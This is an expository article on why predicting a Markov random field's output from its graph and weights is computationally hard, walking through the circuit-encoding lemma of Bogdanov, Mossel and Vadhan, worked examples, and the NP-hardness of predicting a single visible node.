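# The computational hardness of predicting a Markov random field's behaviour from its parameters

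## What do the parameters of a Markov random field specify?

A Markov random field (MRF) is a probability model that uses a graph to describe many variables together. Each node stands for one variable. Each edge joins two variables that directly influence each other, and it carries a small table of numbers, called weights, that make some combinations of the two values more likely than others. In the best-known example, the Ising model of a magnet, the nodes are atoms whose spins point up or down, and the weights make neighbouring spins more likely to agree. Wainwright and Jordan, in *Graphical models, exponential families, and variational inference*, describe several decades of use in image processing, where each node is a pixel and the weights make smooth pictures more likely. Physicists also call MRFs spin systems or Gibbs distributions, and statisticians call them undirected graphical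 models.

A Markov random field's parameters are its graph and weights, which together completely determine its probability distribution. But someone who knows all of these parameters may still be unable to work out what the model will output.

The answer matters to interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained AI model does by examining its internals. A researcher with access to a network has all its weights, but it is an open question which facts about the network's behaviour anyone can compute from them in a reasonable time. An MRF is much simpler than a language model, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it, and the gap between having the parameters and knowing their consequences already appears in examples small enough to check by hand.

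### The definition

Suppose the graph has n nodes and each node takes the value 0 or 1. A state x assigns a value to every node. For each edge (u, v), a function $w_{uv}$ gives a non-negative number for each pair of values that the two nodes can take. The probability of a state is then

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{(u,v)\in E} w_{uv}(x_u, x_v), \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\ \prod_{(u,v)\in E} w_{uv}(y_u, y_v),$$

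where E is the set of edges and the sum runs over all possible states y. The product is the state's unnormalised weight. Z, the partition function, is the total of the unnormalised weights of all states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. (If Z is zero the formula defines nothing, so every model below has a nonzero Z.)

Bogdanov, Mossel and Vadhan (2008) use this definition in *The Complexity of Distinguishing Markov Random Fields*. Wainwright and Jordan use a more general one, which attaches a weight function to every clique, meaning every set of nodes in which each pair shares an edge. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that restricting the weights to edges strengthens a hardness result, because if prediction is hard for models with edge weights alone, it is also hard for the larger family that contains them.

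The description is short. A model with 300 binary nodes, each with three neighbours, has 450 edges. With four weights per edge, that makes 1,800 numbers, which would fit on a few printed pages.

### A path of three nodes

Suppose three nodes in a row, a – b – c, can each be 0 or 1, which gives eight states. Both edges have the same table, which assigns weight 0 if the two neighbours are both 1 and weight 1 otherwise. Two adjacent nodes therefore cannot both be 1.

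| State (a b c) | Weight on a–b | Weight on b–c | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five states remain, so Z = 5. The middle node is 1 in one of the five, so its probability of being 1 is 1/5. Each end node is 1 in two of the five, so its probability is 2/5.

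Even here, the weights do not directly give the probability that a node is 1. The table on the edge a–b treats a and b alike, yet the other edge makes a equal 1 twice as often as b. Attaching a fourth node d to c, with the same table again, raises the number of allowed states to eight. Node a is 1 in three of them, so its probability drops from 2/5 to 3/8, although the table on its only edge has not changed. Wainwright and Jordan warn that, in general, the weight functions of an undirected model need not have any obvious relation to the probabilities of the nodes they connect. In a directed model (a Bayesian network), each factor is itself a conditional probability and has a meaning on its own.

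Each allowed state corresponds to an independent set, which is a set of nodes with no two adjacent. With these weights, Z is the number of independent sets in the graph.

### Why adding up the states fails

The table lists every state, so each additional binary node doubles its length. Wainwright and Jordan say that brute force is already infeasible for a graph of about 100 binary nodes, a size they call small for many applications. The 300-node model with its 1,800 weights has $2^{300}$ states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A machine that added a billion billion terms every second would need about $2 \times 10^{72}$ seconds to sum over them, while the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Calculating the probability that a single node is 1 is hardly easier, because half of the states still enter that sum.

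However, Z can be easy to compute even when the sum that defines it is long. One example is a path of 300 nodes with the same rule against adjacent 1s. If the last node is 0, the other 299 can form any allowed state. If it is 1, its neighbour must be 0, and the remaining 298 can form any allowed state. The count for a path is therefore the sum of the counts for the two next shorter paths (5 = 3 + 2, 8 = 5 + 3), so about 300 additions replace the sum of $2^{300}$ terms. Some families of models allow shortcuts like this. Showing that other families allow none requires an argument that covers every possible method, including undiscovered ones, and complexity theory provides such arguments.

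### Hidden nodes and the distance between two models

An observer often sees only some of a model's nodes. The others, called hidden nodes, affect the model's output but do not appear in it. From here on, a model's behaviour means the distribution of its visible nodes when someone samples it. The probability of each setting of the visible nodes is the sum of the probabilities of all states that contain that setting. The resulting distribution is called a marginal, as is the distribution of a single node, like the 1/5 and 2/5 above.

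If the middle node of the three-node path is hidden, the visible output (0, 0) arises from two states, 0 0 0 and 0 1 0, and has probability 2/5. The outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have probability 1/5 each. The end nodes share no edge, but the hidden node makes them dependent. Both are 1 with probability 1/5, whereas two independent nodes that are each 1 with probability 2/5 would both be 1 with probability 4/25.

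The parameters of a Markov random field determine its behaviour, but different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling every entry in one edge's table also doubles Z, so all probabilities stay the same. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a hidden part of the graph with no connection to the visible nodes can also change arbitrarily without affecting the output.

To compare two behaviours one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The total variation distance between distributions μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Feng, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems*, state it in two equivalent forms:

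$$d(\mu,\nu) = \max_{A}\,\bigl(\mu(A) - \nu(A)\bigr) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\,\lvert \mu(x) - \nu(x)\rvert .$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no possible outcome. Bogdanov and colleagues call it statistical distance.

Compare the path above with a second path whose weights all equal 1, which makes every state equally likely. With only the end nodes visible, the second model gives each of the four outputs probability 0.25, while the first gives them 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The differences are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and half their sum is 0.15. The event "both ends are 0" separates the models best, with probability 0.40 under the first and 0.25 under the second. If a fair coin decides which model produces an output, someone who sees that one output can name the right model at most 57.5% of the time.

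The distance between the same two models depends on which nodes are visible. It is 0.30 if only the middle node is visible and 0.375 if all three are. Hiding nodes can shrink the distance but never increase it.

### Four things that "predicting the behaviour" can mean

The most literal reading is the probability of one complete output. When every node is visible, the unnormalised weight of a state is easy to compute (450 table lookups and a product, in the 300-node model), and only the normalising constant Z is hard. The ratio between the probabilities of two states is also easy to compute because Z cancels, so we can learn that one state is seven times as likely as another even if we can't compute the probability of either. When some nodes are hidden, the unnormalised weight of an output is a long sum too.

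A more modest aim is to compute the marginal of one node. The probability that node v is 1 equals $Z_{v=1}/Z$, where $Z_{v=1}$ is the sum of the weights of the states in which v is 1. An approximate answer might be enough, depending on the kind of error allowed. An additive error of 0.01 means that the estimate lies within 0.01 of the true value, while a relative error of 1% means that it lies within 1% of the true value. If the true value is $10^{-20}$, an estimate of zero satisfies the additive bound but not the relative one. This difference would be crucial when estimating the probability of a rare and dangerous output.

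Someone might instead have two sets of parameters and want the distance between the two models on a given set of visible nodes. This is the natural way to ask whether a change in the weights has changed the behaviour. The distance is a single number, and it might conceivably be easier to compute than any of the probabilities it depends on.

The last task is sampling, which means producing random outputs with the right frequencies. A sampler does not have to report any probabilities. Feng and colleagues define sampling and estimating Z separately. Under their definitions, a sampling procedure returns a random state from a distribution within total variation distance ε of the true one, while an approximate counting procedure returns a number between (1 − ε)Z and (1 + ε)Z with probability at least 0.99. Samples do give rough estimates of marginals. The share of 10,000 independent draws in which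 a node is 1 estimates its probability with a standard error of at most 0.005. This error is additive, so the estimate is of no use for a probability of $10^{-20}$.

Wainwright and Jordan's list of inference problems also includes computing conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two marginals, and finding the most probable state. Finding that state is a maximisation problem, and the arguments below do not depend on it.

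### The complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem covers a whole family of inputs, such as all graphs with all possible weight tables. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 300, a cubic algorithm takes around 27 million steps, while listing every configuration of 300 binary variables takes about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

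P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class in which every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is deciding whether a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into one output bit, is satisfiable, meaning that some input makes it output 1. Such an input can be verified by running the circuit once, but no known method for finding one is fast on all circuits.

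Two more classes, RP and BPP, allow the algorithm to make random choices. An algorithm for a problem in RP never answers yes when the correct answer is no, and answers yes at least half of the time when the correct answer is yes. Repeating it twenty times reduces the chance of error to below one in a million. An algorithm for a problem in BPP may err in either direction, but must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Every problem in P is in RP, and every problem in RP is in both NP and BPP.

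#P (pronounced "sharp P") is about counting. The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, which writes the class as #NP, puts the contrast in plain terms: NP concerns whether a solution exists, and the counting class concerns how many there are. Whoever can count the solutions can also see whether the count is zero, so a #P-hard problem, one at least as hard as every counting problem in the class, is at least as hard as anything in NP. It can be far harder than the matching yes-or-no question. Every graph has an independent set, because the empty set qualifies, yet the exact number of independent sets is #P-hard to compute even when no node has more than three neighbours, a known result on which Feng and colleagues build. That number is the Z of the models in the examples above.

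Proofs of such statements use reductions, which efficiently translate one problem into another. In the simplest kind, a polynomial-time procedure converts each input of problem A into an input of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B then yields a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem into it, not the reverse. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* gives Cooper's proof of a similar result for Bayesian networks, the directed relatives of MRFs. A Bayesian network can encode a satisfiability problem, so a general method of inference for such networks would solve satisfiability. The corresponding proof for MRFs encodes a circuit in the edge weights.

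Estimating a quantity is not a yes-or-no question, but its hardness can be studied through a promise problem. Goldreich (2005), in *On Promise Problems*, defines a promise problem as a division of all inputs into yes-instances, no-instances and disallowed ones. The algorithm must separate the yes-instances from the no-instances and may answer anything on the rest. Even, Selman and Yacobi introduced the idea in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (1984). Bogdanov and colleagues use it for the distance between two MRFs. The answer is yes if the distance is at most 1/3 and no if it is at least 2/3, and the promise rules out distances in between. Anyone who could estimate the distance to within 0.1 could solve this problem by checking whether the estimate is below 1/2, so if the promise problem is hard, estimating the distance that accurately is hard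 too.

A promise may also be one that the solver cannot verify quickly. Goldreich contrasts problems that begin "given a planar graph", a condition that a program can test quickly, with problems that begin "given a Hamiltonian graph" (one with a round trip that visits every node exactly once), a condition that is itself hard to test. The promise can only help the solver, so a problem that stays hard despite it is hard in a stronger sense.

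### What a hardness result establishes

If a prediction task is NP-hard, any polynomial-time method that is right on every input could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This holds whether the method inspects the weights one by one, looks for patterns among them or trains another model to read them.

The words "on every input" limit the theorem to worst-case hardness, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many easy inputs. Goldreich gives an example from satisfiability: if at least one in n of all assignments to a formula's n variables satisfies it, then trying a number of random assignments proportional to n will probably find one. *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* adds that probability models often have structure that an algorithm can exploit. Proving that typical inputs are hard requires a different theory, and the survey *Average-Case Complexity*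 reports that even defining a problem and an efficient algorithm in that theory raises subtle difficulties.

The theorems also depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP or, for randomized methods, that NP differs from RP. The second assumption is slightly stronger, since P = NP would imply NP = RP. Most complexity theorists believe both. In November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. This is an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers, and specialists had regarded it since the late 1970s as an easier problem to solve first. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that software had checked Anthropic's proof but no human mathematician had, and that Anthropic's paper expressly leaves P versus NP unresolved.

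## How can a circuit be written into the weights?

The hardness proofs for Markov random fields rely on a procedure that turns a Boolean circuit into a weighted graph. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the result in a lemma that they use for all their theorems. Given a circuit C with n input bits and one output bit, the procedure produces an MRF whose nodes take the values 0 and 1 and have at most three neighbours each. The MRF has n visible nodes, which correspond to the circuit's input bits. If at least one input makes C output 1, the distribution of the visible nodes is within total variation distance $2^{-n}$ of the uniform distribution over all such inputs.

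For a circuit with 100 inputs, $2^{-100}$ is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so the difference is far too small to observe. The procedure runs in polynomial time and doesn't require knowing a satisfying input. For example, let N be the product of two unknown primes, and let the circuit take two numbers and output 1 if their product is N, neither is 1, and the smaller comes first. Anyone who knows N can write down this circuit and then the weights of the matching MRF. The circuit's only satisfying input is the pair of prime factors of N, so a sample from the model would almost always contain those factors.

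### A node for each way of setting a gate

If each wire of a circuit is represented by one node, weights of zero cannot enforce an AND gate, because an edge involves only two nodes while the gate relates three wires. If a and b are the inputs and c is the output, the correct combinations (a, b, c) are (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). The combination (1,1,0) is wrong, but each pair of values in it also occurs in a correct combination: a = b = 1 in the fourth, a = 1 and c = 0 in the third, and b = 1 and c = 0 in the second. A zero weight that excluded (1,1,0) would therefore exclude a correct combination too.

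Bogdanov and colleagues instead create nodes for each combination of a gate and a complete setting of its wires. They treat each input bit as a gate with two possible settings, 0 and 1. An AND or OR gate has four settings that agree with its function, one for each pair of input values. (Their proof allows for up to eight, which is more than necessary but harmless.) They assume that each gate has at most two inputs and that NOT gates act only on input bits. Any circuit can be converted to this form. Each setting will later get a group of nodes, but the logic is easier to follow with one.

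Two settings conflict if they belong to the same gate, or if they give different values to a wire that runs from one gate to the other. An edge between conflicting settings prevents both from being chosen. The construction leaves out every setting of the output gate whose output is 0, and only this omission forces the circuit to output 1. If those settings were included, the visible nodes would follow the uniform distribution over all inputs.

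The circuit "x₁ AND x₂" has three gates: two input bits and the AND gate. Its settings are x₁ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₂ = 1 and, for the AND gate, only the setting in which both inputs and the output are 1. There are four conflicts. The two settings of x₁ exclude each other, as do the two settings of x₂, and the AND setting excludes both x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Drawn as a graph, the settings form a path:

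(x₁ = 1) – (x₁ = 0) – (AND) – (x₂ = 0) – (x₂ = 1)

A choice of settings without conflicts is an independent set of this graph. If it includes one setting for every gate, it describes a correct evaluation of the whole circuit with output 1, so it corresponds to a satisfying input. Each satisfying input produces exactly one such choice, because the input determines the value on every wire. No independent set can be larger, since two settings of the same gate always conflict. A circuit with s gates is therefore satisfiable exactly when its graph has an independent set of size s. This is the standard reduction from circuit satisfiability to the independent set problem.

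The reduction shows that finding the largest independent set is hard, but a probability model also gives weight to the smaller ones. The path of five settings has 13 independent sets, only one of which has three members. If each setting were a single node and all allowed states had weight 1, the model would represent a complete evaluation with probability 1/13. It would output (1,1), the only satisfying input, in two of the 13 states.

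In larger circuits the problem gets worse, because incomplete choices can vastly outnumber complete ones. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* describes the same narrow margin when the reduction starts from a logical formula. If the formula is satisfiable, the graph has an independent set of some size k. Otherwise, its largest independent set has size at most k − 1. A useful encoding must turn this difference of one node into a large difference in weight.

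### The blow-up

An older technique, the blow-up, does this by copying nodes. Bogdanov and colleagues trace it to a 1986 paper by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani and to a later book by Sinclair. *Counting, Sampling and Integrating*, a set of lectures by Jerrum (2003), uses a simple version to show that even approximating the number of independent sets is hard. Jerrum replaces each node of a graph with a block of r copies. If two nodes were joined by an edge, he connects every copy of one to every copy of the other.

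An independent set in the new graph can contain any of the $2^r - 1$ non-empty selections of copies from a block. An independent set of k nodes in the original graph therefore corresponds to $(2^r-1)^k$ independent sets in the new one. For a graph of n nodes, Jerrum chooses r = n + 2. The new graph then has at least $(2^r-1)^k$ independent sets if the original has one of size k, and otherwise at most $2^n(2^r-1)^{k-1}$, which is less than half as many.

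For the path of five settings, the rule gives seven copies of each node. The single complete choice then accounts for 127³ = 2,048,383 independent sets. The six choices with two members together account for 96,774, and the remaining six together account for 636. The probability of a complete evaluation rises from 7.7% to about 95%.

However, the number of neighbours grows with the number of copies. In this small example, a copy of the AND setting, which has two conflicts, has 14 neighbours. To keep this number bounded, Jerrum uses an idea of Luby and Vigoda and starts from graphs in which no node has more than four neighbours. The argument then requires 297 copies per node, so a copy can have 4 × 297 = 1,188 neighbours. Dyer, Frieze and Jerrum lowered the maximum number of neighbours to 25 with a more complicated reduction, and later work lowered it further.

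Unless NP = RP, no encoding can get the degree down to three with plain independent sets, where the weights only forbid adjacent 1s. As Jerrum reports, Luby and Vigoda found an efficient algorithm that samples independent sets almost uniformly when no node has more than four neighbours. If such graphs could represent the satisfying inputs of every circuit, the algorithm would find those inputs efficiently.

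### Weighted cycles

Bogdanov and colleagues keep the copies but add a second kind of edge. For a circuit with s gates, each setting gets a group of r = 8s nodes, which the construction connects in a cycle. The edges along the cycle carry the "inner" weights, and the edges between conflicting groups carry the "outer" weights:

| Values of the two neighbours | Inner weight | Outer weight |
|---|---|---|
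| both 0 | 1 | 1 |
| one 0, one 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 0 |

The inner weight of 0 gives probability zero to any state in which two neighbours on the same cycle differ. The r nodes of a group must therefore be all 0, which we call off, or all 1, which we call on. A cycle of r nodes has r edges, so a group multiplies the weight of the state by $2^r$ when it is on and by 1 when it is off. The blow-up amplifies by almost the same factor, since it provides $2^r - 1$ selections for each block.

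Weighted cycles need fewer edges between groups than the blow-up does. In the blow-up, the copies can take different values, so every copy in one block needs an edge to every copy in the other. The copies on a weighted cycle always agree, so a single outer edge between two groups prevents both from being on. With 24 copies per setting, the example would need 4 × 24² = 2,304 edges under the blow-up, while the weighted version has 120 edges along the cycles and four between them.

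The copies also limit each node to three neighbours, even when one input bit feeds hundreds of gates. Each node has two neighbours on its own cycle, and the construction gives it at most one outer edge. A circuit with s gates has at most 8s groups, so each group conflicts with at most 8s − 1 others. Each group has 8s nodes, which is enough to use a different node for each conflict.

A single node with a very large weight would amplify as well as a cycle, and the definition of an MRF allows weights of any size. But a setting's conflicts would then all meet at one node, and its degree would grow with the circuit. A cycle whose inner weights were 1, 0 and 1 would spread out the conflicts without amplifying anything, and the example would again have 13 equally likely states.

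The visible node for input xᵢ is the first node in the group for the setting xᵢ = 1. This node is 1 when the group is on and 0 when the group is off. All other nodes are hidden.

### Bounding the weight of the other states

The proof compares the states that represent satisfying inputs with all the others. In a state that represents a satisfying input, exactly one group is on for each of the s gates, so the state has weight $2^{rs}$. This weight is the same for every satisfying input, so the resulting distribution is uniform.

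In every other state with non-zero weight, at least one gate has no group on. The outer edges allow at most one group per gate, and a state with one group on for all s gates and no conflicts would represent a satisfying input. Suppose that k gates have a group on, where k is at most s − 1. There are $\binom{s}{k}$ ways to choose these gates and at most 8 settings for each, and the weight of the state is $2^{rk}$. The total weight of all these states is therefore at most

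$$\sum_{k=0}^{s-1}\binom{s}{k}\,8^k\,2^{rk}\;\le\;2^s\cdot 8^s\cdot 2^{r(s-1)}\;=\;2^{4s-r}\cdot 2^{rs}\;=\;2^{-4s}\cdot 2^{rs}.$$

The last step uses r = 8s. The factor $2^s \cdot 8^s = 2^{4s}$ accounts for the number of incomplete states, and the missing group lowers the probability of each by a factor of at least $2^{8s}$. Bogdanov and colleagues state the weaker bound $2^{-s}\cdot 2^{rs}$, which is enough for the lemma.

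If the circuit is satisfiable, at least one state has weight $2^{rs}$, so the model is in a state of any other weight with probability at most $2^{-4s}$. Given that the model is in a state of weight $2^{rs}$, the visible nodes are exactly uniform over the satisfying inputs. Their overall distribution is therefore within total variation distance $2^{-4s}$ of uniform over those inputs. This distance is smaller than $2^{-n}$ because the n input bits count among the s gates.

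The construction is efficient, although the resulting model is large. The model has at most 8s groups of 8s nodes, or 64s² nodes in total. A circuit with 1,000 gates, each with four settings, would become a model with about 32 million nodes. This increase is polynomial, which is enough for a reduction.

### The complete model for x₁ AND x₂

For the circuit "x₁ AND x₂", s = 3 and r = 24, so the model has five groups and 120 nodes. Of its $2^{120}$ states (about $10^{36}$), only 13 have non-zero weight, one for each independent set of the path. One of these states has three groups on, six have two, five have one, and in the last all nodes are 0. The partition function is therefore

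$$Z = 2^{72} + 6\cdot 2^{48} + 5\cdot 2^{24} + 1.$$

The two visible nodes show whether the groups for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 are on. Sorting the 13 states by what these nodes show gives the complete behaviour of the model:

| Visible output | Total weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $2^{72} + 2^{48}$ | about 0.9999997 |
| (1, 0) | $2\cdot 2^{48} + 2^{24}$ | about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| (0, 1) | $2\cdot 2^{48} + 2^{24}$ | about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
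| (0, 0) | $2^{48} + 3\cdot 2^{24} + 1$ | about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The model outputs something other than (1,1) about three times in ten million. The full state fails to represent a correct evaluation slightly more often, 3.6 times in ten million. The difference comes from one state in which the groups for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 are on but the AND group is off, so the visible output is right although the evaluation is incomplete. Both probabilities are far below the general bound of $2^{-12}$, or 1 in 4,096.

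If an OR gate replaces the AND gate, three settings of the output gate survive instead of one, and the model has seven groups and 168 nodes. Three states now have weight $2^{72}$, one for each of the satisfying inputs (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and

$$Z = 3\cdot 2^{72} + 10\cdot 2^{48} + 7\cdot 2^{24} + 1.$$

Each of the three outputs has a probability of almost exactly 1/3. The visible node for x₁, which was nearly always 1 in the AND model, now equals 1 in two thirds of the samples.

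The circuit "x₁ AND (NOT x₁)" is never satisfied. Like "x₁ AND x₂", it has three gates and five settings, so its model also has 120 nodes. But no state has more than two groups on, and $Z = 4\cdot 2^{48} + 5\cdot 2^{24} + 1$, about four million times smaller than for "x₁ AND x₂". The model is still a valid probability distribution, because the state in which all nodes are 0 always has weight 1. Its visible node is 1 about half the time, but this doesn't describe satisfying inputs, since there are none. The lemma guarantees nothing about the output in this case.

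In any model built this way, dividing Z by $2^{rs}$ and rounding down gives the exact number of satisfying inputs, which is 1, 3 and 0 in the three examples.

### An encoding without zero weights

Circuits can also be encoded without zeros in the tables, which forbid some states completely. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021), in *Learning to Sample from Censored Markov Random Fields*, later encoded circuits in an Ising model, where all weights are positive. ("Censored" nodes are hidden nodes.) Each node takes the value −1 or +1. An edge with coupling J multiplies the weight of a state by $e^{J}$ if its two nodes agree and by $e^{-J}$ if they differ. A node can also have a bias θ, which multiplies the weight by $e^{\theta}$ or $e^{-\theta}$ depending on the node's value.

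Their building block is a NAND gate, which outputs false only when both inputs are true. Copies of this gate are enough to build any circuit. The gate consists of two input nodes and one output node. For a positive number δ, the coupling is −δ between the inputs and −2δ between each input and the output, and the biases are δ on each input and 2δ on the output. If +1 stands for true, the eight states have these weights:

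| Inputs | Weight with the correct output | Weight with the wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | $e^{3\delta}$ | $e^{-\delta}$ |
| +1, −1 | $e^{3\delta}$ | $e^{-\delta}$ |
| −1, +1 | $e^{3\delta}$ | $e^{-\delta}$ |
| −1, −1 | $e^{3\delta}$ | $e^{-9\delta}$ |

A wrong output is at least $e^{4\delta}$ times less likely than the correct one. The four correct states also have equal weight, so the gate gives nearly the same total weight to every combination of inputs. If it didn't, adding it to an existing model would distort the distribution of the earlier nodes. Moitra and colleagues show that each new gate changes that distribution by at most $5e^{-4\delta}$ in total variation distance. With δ = 2n, the errors from a polynomial number of gates add up to order $e^{-n}$.

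This method needs only one new node per gate instead of several long cycles. It can use one node per wire because graded weights can penalise a wrong triple that zeros on pairs cannot exclude. But the couplings grow with n, and an input that feeds many gates has many neighbours. The basic version also encodes a different kind of computation, which passes independent random bits through a circuit. The visible nodes therefore imitate the output of an efficient randomised program, and anyone could produce the same samples by running that program.

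To restrict the circuit to satisfying inputs, Moitra and colleagues force selected nodes to take chosen values by giving them a very large bias. If the circuit checks solutions to an NP problem and its output is forced to be true, the random input bits must form a valid solution. The model can then compute further on that solution before it produces its visible output. They conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the parameters of such a model can reveal essentially nothing about its behaviour.

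In *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization*, Bresler, Koehler and Moitra (2018) point out that the 2008 construction needs at least one hidden node per gate, and that its hard cases are highly complex because they come from a series of circuit manipulations. The small AND model has 118 hidden nodes and two visible ones. The proportion of hidden nodes is easy to reduce, however. Moitra and colleagues note, for their own construction, that one can attach many visible nodes to each output, all nearly certain to equal it, until most of the model is visible. The complexity of the hard cases is a more serious limitation, because the lemma gives no reason to think that a model fitted to real data would contain such a circuit.

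### What the individual weights reveal

In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, every weight is 0, 1 or 2, and every edge carries one of two tables. An inner edge makes its two nodes equal and favours the value 1. An outer edge prevents its two nodes from both being 1. The model has no large or very precise numbers and no complicated interactions between many nodes at once, so the difficulty cannot come from these.

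Someone given the 120-node model without explanation could sort its 124 edges into the two kinds, replace each cycle with a single on-off switch and find the path of five switches. If they were also told which switch stands for which setting, they could reconstruct the AND gate. The same steps take polynomial time on a model built from a circuit with thousands of gates, and they explain the role of every node and weight. But they only recover the circuit, and predicting the visible nodes still requires finding out which inputs satisfy it. That depends on how all the gates act together.

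## Can even one output bit be predicted from the parameters?

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to predict whether a single visible node is usually 1 or usually 0, even with a guarantee that the node almost never changes its value from one sample to the next. Prediction is therefore hard even for someone who doesn't need a complete description of the model's visible output.

### Circuits whose satisfying inputs agree on one bit

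The proof starts from a promise problem about circuits called CKTDIST. Each instance is a circuit with at least one satisfying input, and the promise is that the first variable, x₁, has the same value in every satisfying input. The answer is yes if this value is 1 and no if it is 0.

Here are four small circuits, with the probability that the visible node for x₁ is 1 in the Markov random field built from each:

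| Circuit | Satisfying inputs (x₁, x₂) | Answer to CKTDIST | Probability that the node for x₁ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | (1,1) | yes | 0.9999998 |
| (NOT x₁) AND x₂ | (0,1) | no | 0.0000001 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | disallowed, since x₁ varies | about 2/3 |
| x₁ AND (NOT x₁) | none | disallowed, since no input satisfies it | about 1/2 |

With 300 inputs, there are too many combinations to check, but the promise still seems to help a lot. A single satisfying combination reveals the answer, so the solver doesn't have to count combinations or compare large groups of them.

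The factoring circuit from the previous section meets the promise because the prime factors of N are its only satisfying input. Anyone with a fast method for CKTDIST could reorder the inputs to put each bit first in turn and recover both factors. This suggests that CKTDIST is difficult, but nobody has shown factoring to be NP-hard, so proving that CKTDIST is NP-hard requires a different argument.

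### Why CKTDIST is NP-hard

Even, Selman and Yacobi studied the following task in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*. A solver receives two logical formulas, knows that exactly one is satisfiable, and has to name it. They proved that this task is NP-hard despite the promise.

Suppose a program can do this quickly. To find out whether a formula φ with n variables is satisfiable, we set x₁ to 0 in one copy and to 1 in another, give both copies to the program, and keep the one it names. We then do the same with x₂ in the copy we kept, and so on. After n calls no variables remain, and we can compute the formula's value directly. If the value is 1, our choices form a satisfying input, and if it is 0, φ is unsatisfiable.

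Some of these pairs break the promise, so the program may answer anything on them. But if both copies are satisfiable, either answer leaves a satisfiable formula. If neither is, the formula was already unsatisfiable, and no answer can produce a final value of 1. When exactly one copy is satisfiable, the promise holds and the program picks the satisfiable one. A satisfiable formula therefore stays satisfiable at every step, and an unsatisfiable one fails the final check.

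In the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁), setting x₁ to 0 leaves x₂, while setting it to 1 leaves a formula that is always false, so the program must select the copy with x₁ = 0. The next pair is "false" for x₂ = 0 and "true" for x₂ = 1, so the program must select x₂ = 1, and the procedure ends with the satisfying input (0,1). For x₁ OR x₂, both copies in the first pair are satisfiable, so the procedure ends with a satisfying input whichever one the program selects.

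Bogdanov and colleagues write the two formulas as circuits C₀ and C₁ and combine them into one circuit that takes an extra input bit b and outputs C₀(x) when b = 0 and C₁(x) when b = 1. If only C₁ is satisfiable, b is 1 in every satisfying input, and if only C₀ is satisfiable, b is always 0. Telling these two cases apart is CKTDIST with b as the first variable.

CKTDIST is unusual among NP-hard problems because both of its answers have short proofs. A satisfying input with x₁ = 1 proves that the answer is yes, and one with x₁ = 0 proves that it is no. If an ordinary yes-or-no problem had this property and were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists do not believe. Goldreich attributes the exception to the pairs that break the promise. A reduction to CKTDIST that never produced such pairs would have the same implausible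 consequence.

The problem also stays hard if the circuit has only one satisfying input. Goldreich reports Valiant and Vazirani's theorem that a randomised algorithm can reduce satisfiability to formulas with at most one solution. If a fast program could predict each bit of a unique solution, we could assemble the bits and check whether they satisfy the formula, which would give NP = RP. The Markov random field matching such a circuit almost always produces one fixed string on its visible nodes, and finding that string from the weights is hard.

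### A node that is nearly constant

By the circuit lemma, in the model built from a satisfiable circuit with n inputs, the visible node for x₁ is 1 with a probability within $2^{-n}$ of the fraction of satisfying inputs in which x₁ = 1. Under the CKTDIST promise, this fraction is exactly 0 or 1. With 100 inputs, the node takes its less common value at most about once in $10^{30}$ samples on average.

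An estimate of the node's probability to within 0.49 would distinguish the two cases, because it would be above one half when the true probability is almost 1 and below one half when it is almost 0. Guessing 0.5 without looking at the weights gives an error of at most 0.5. Improving on that guess by any fixed amount, for every model, is NP-hard.

The difficulty of predicting the node is computational rather than due to randomness. In a model with 100 inputs, the node's entropy is below $10^{-28}$ bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin, and a single sample would reveal its usual value. The parameters also determine this value, but no known method can find it from them in a reasonable time for every such model. Once found, the value is easy to prove, because one state with the maximum weight $2^{rs}$ shows which value the node nearly always takes.

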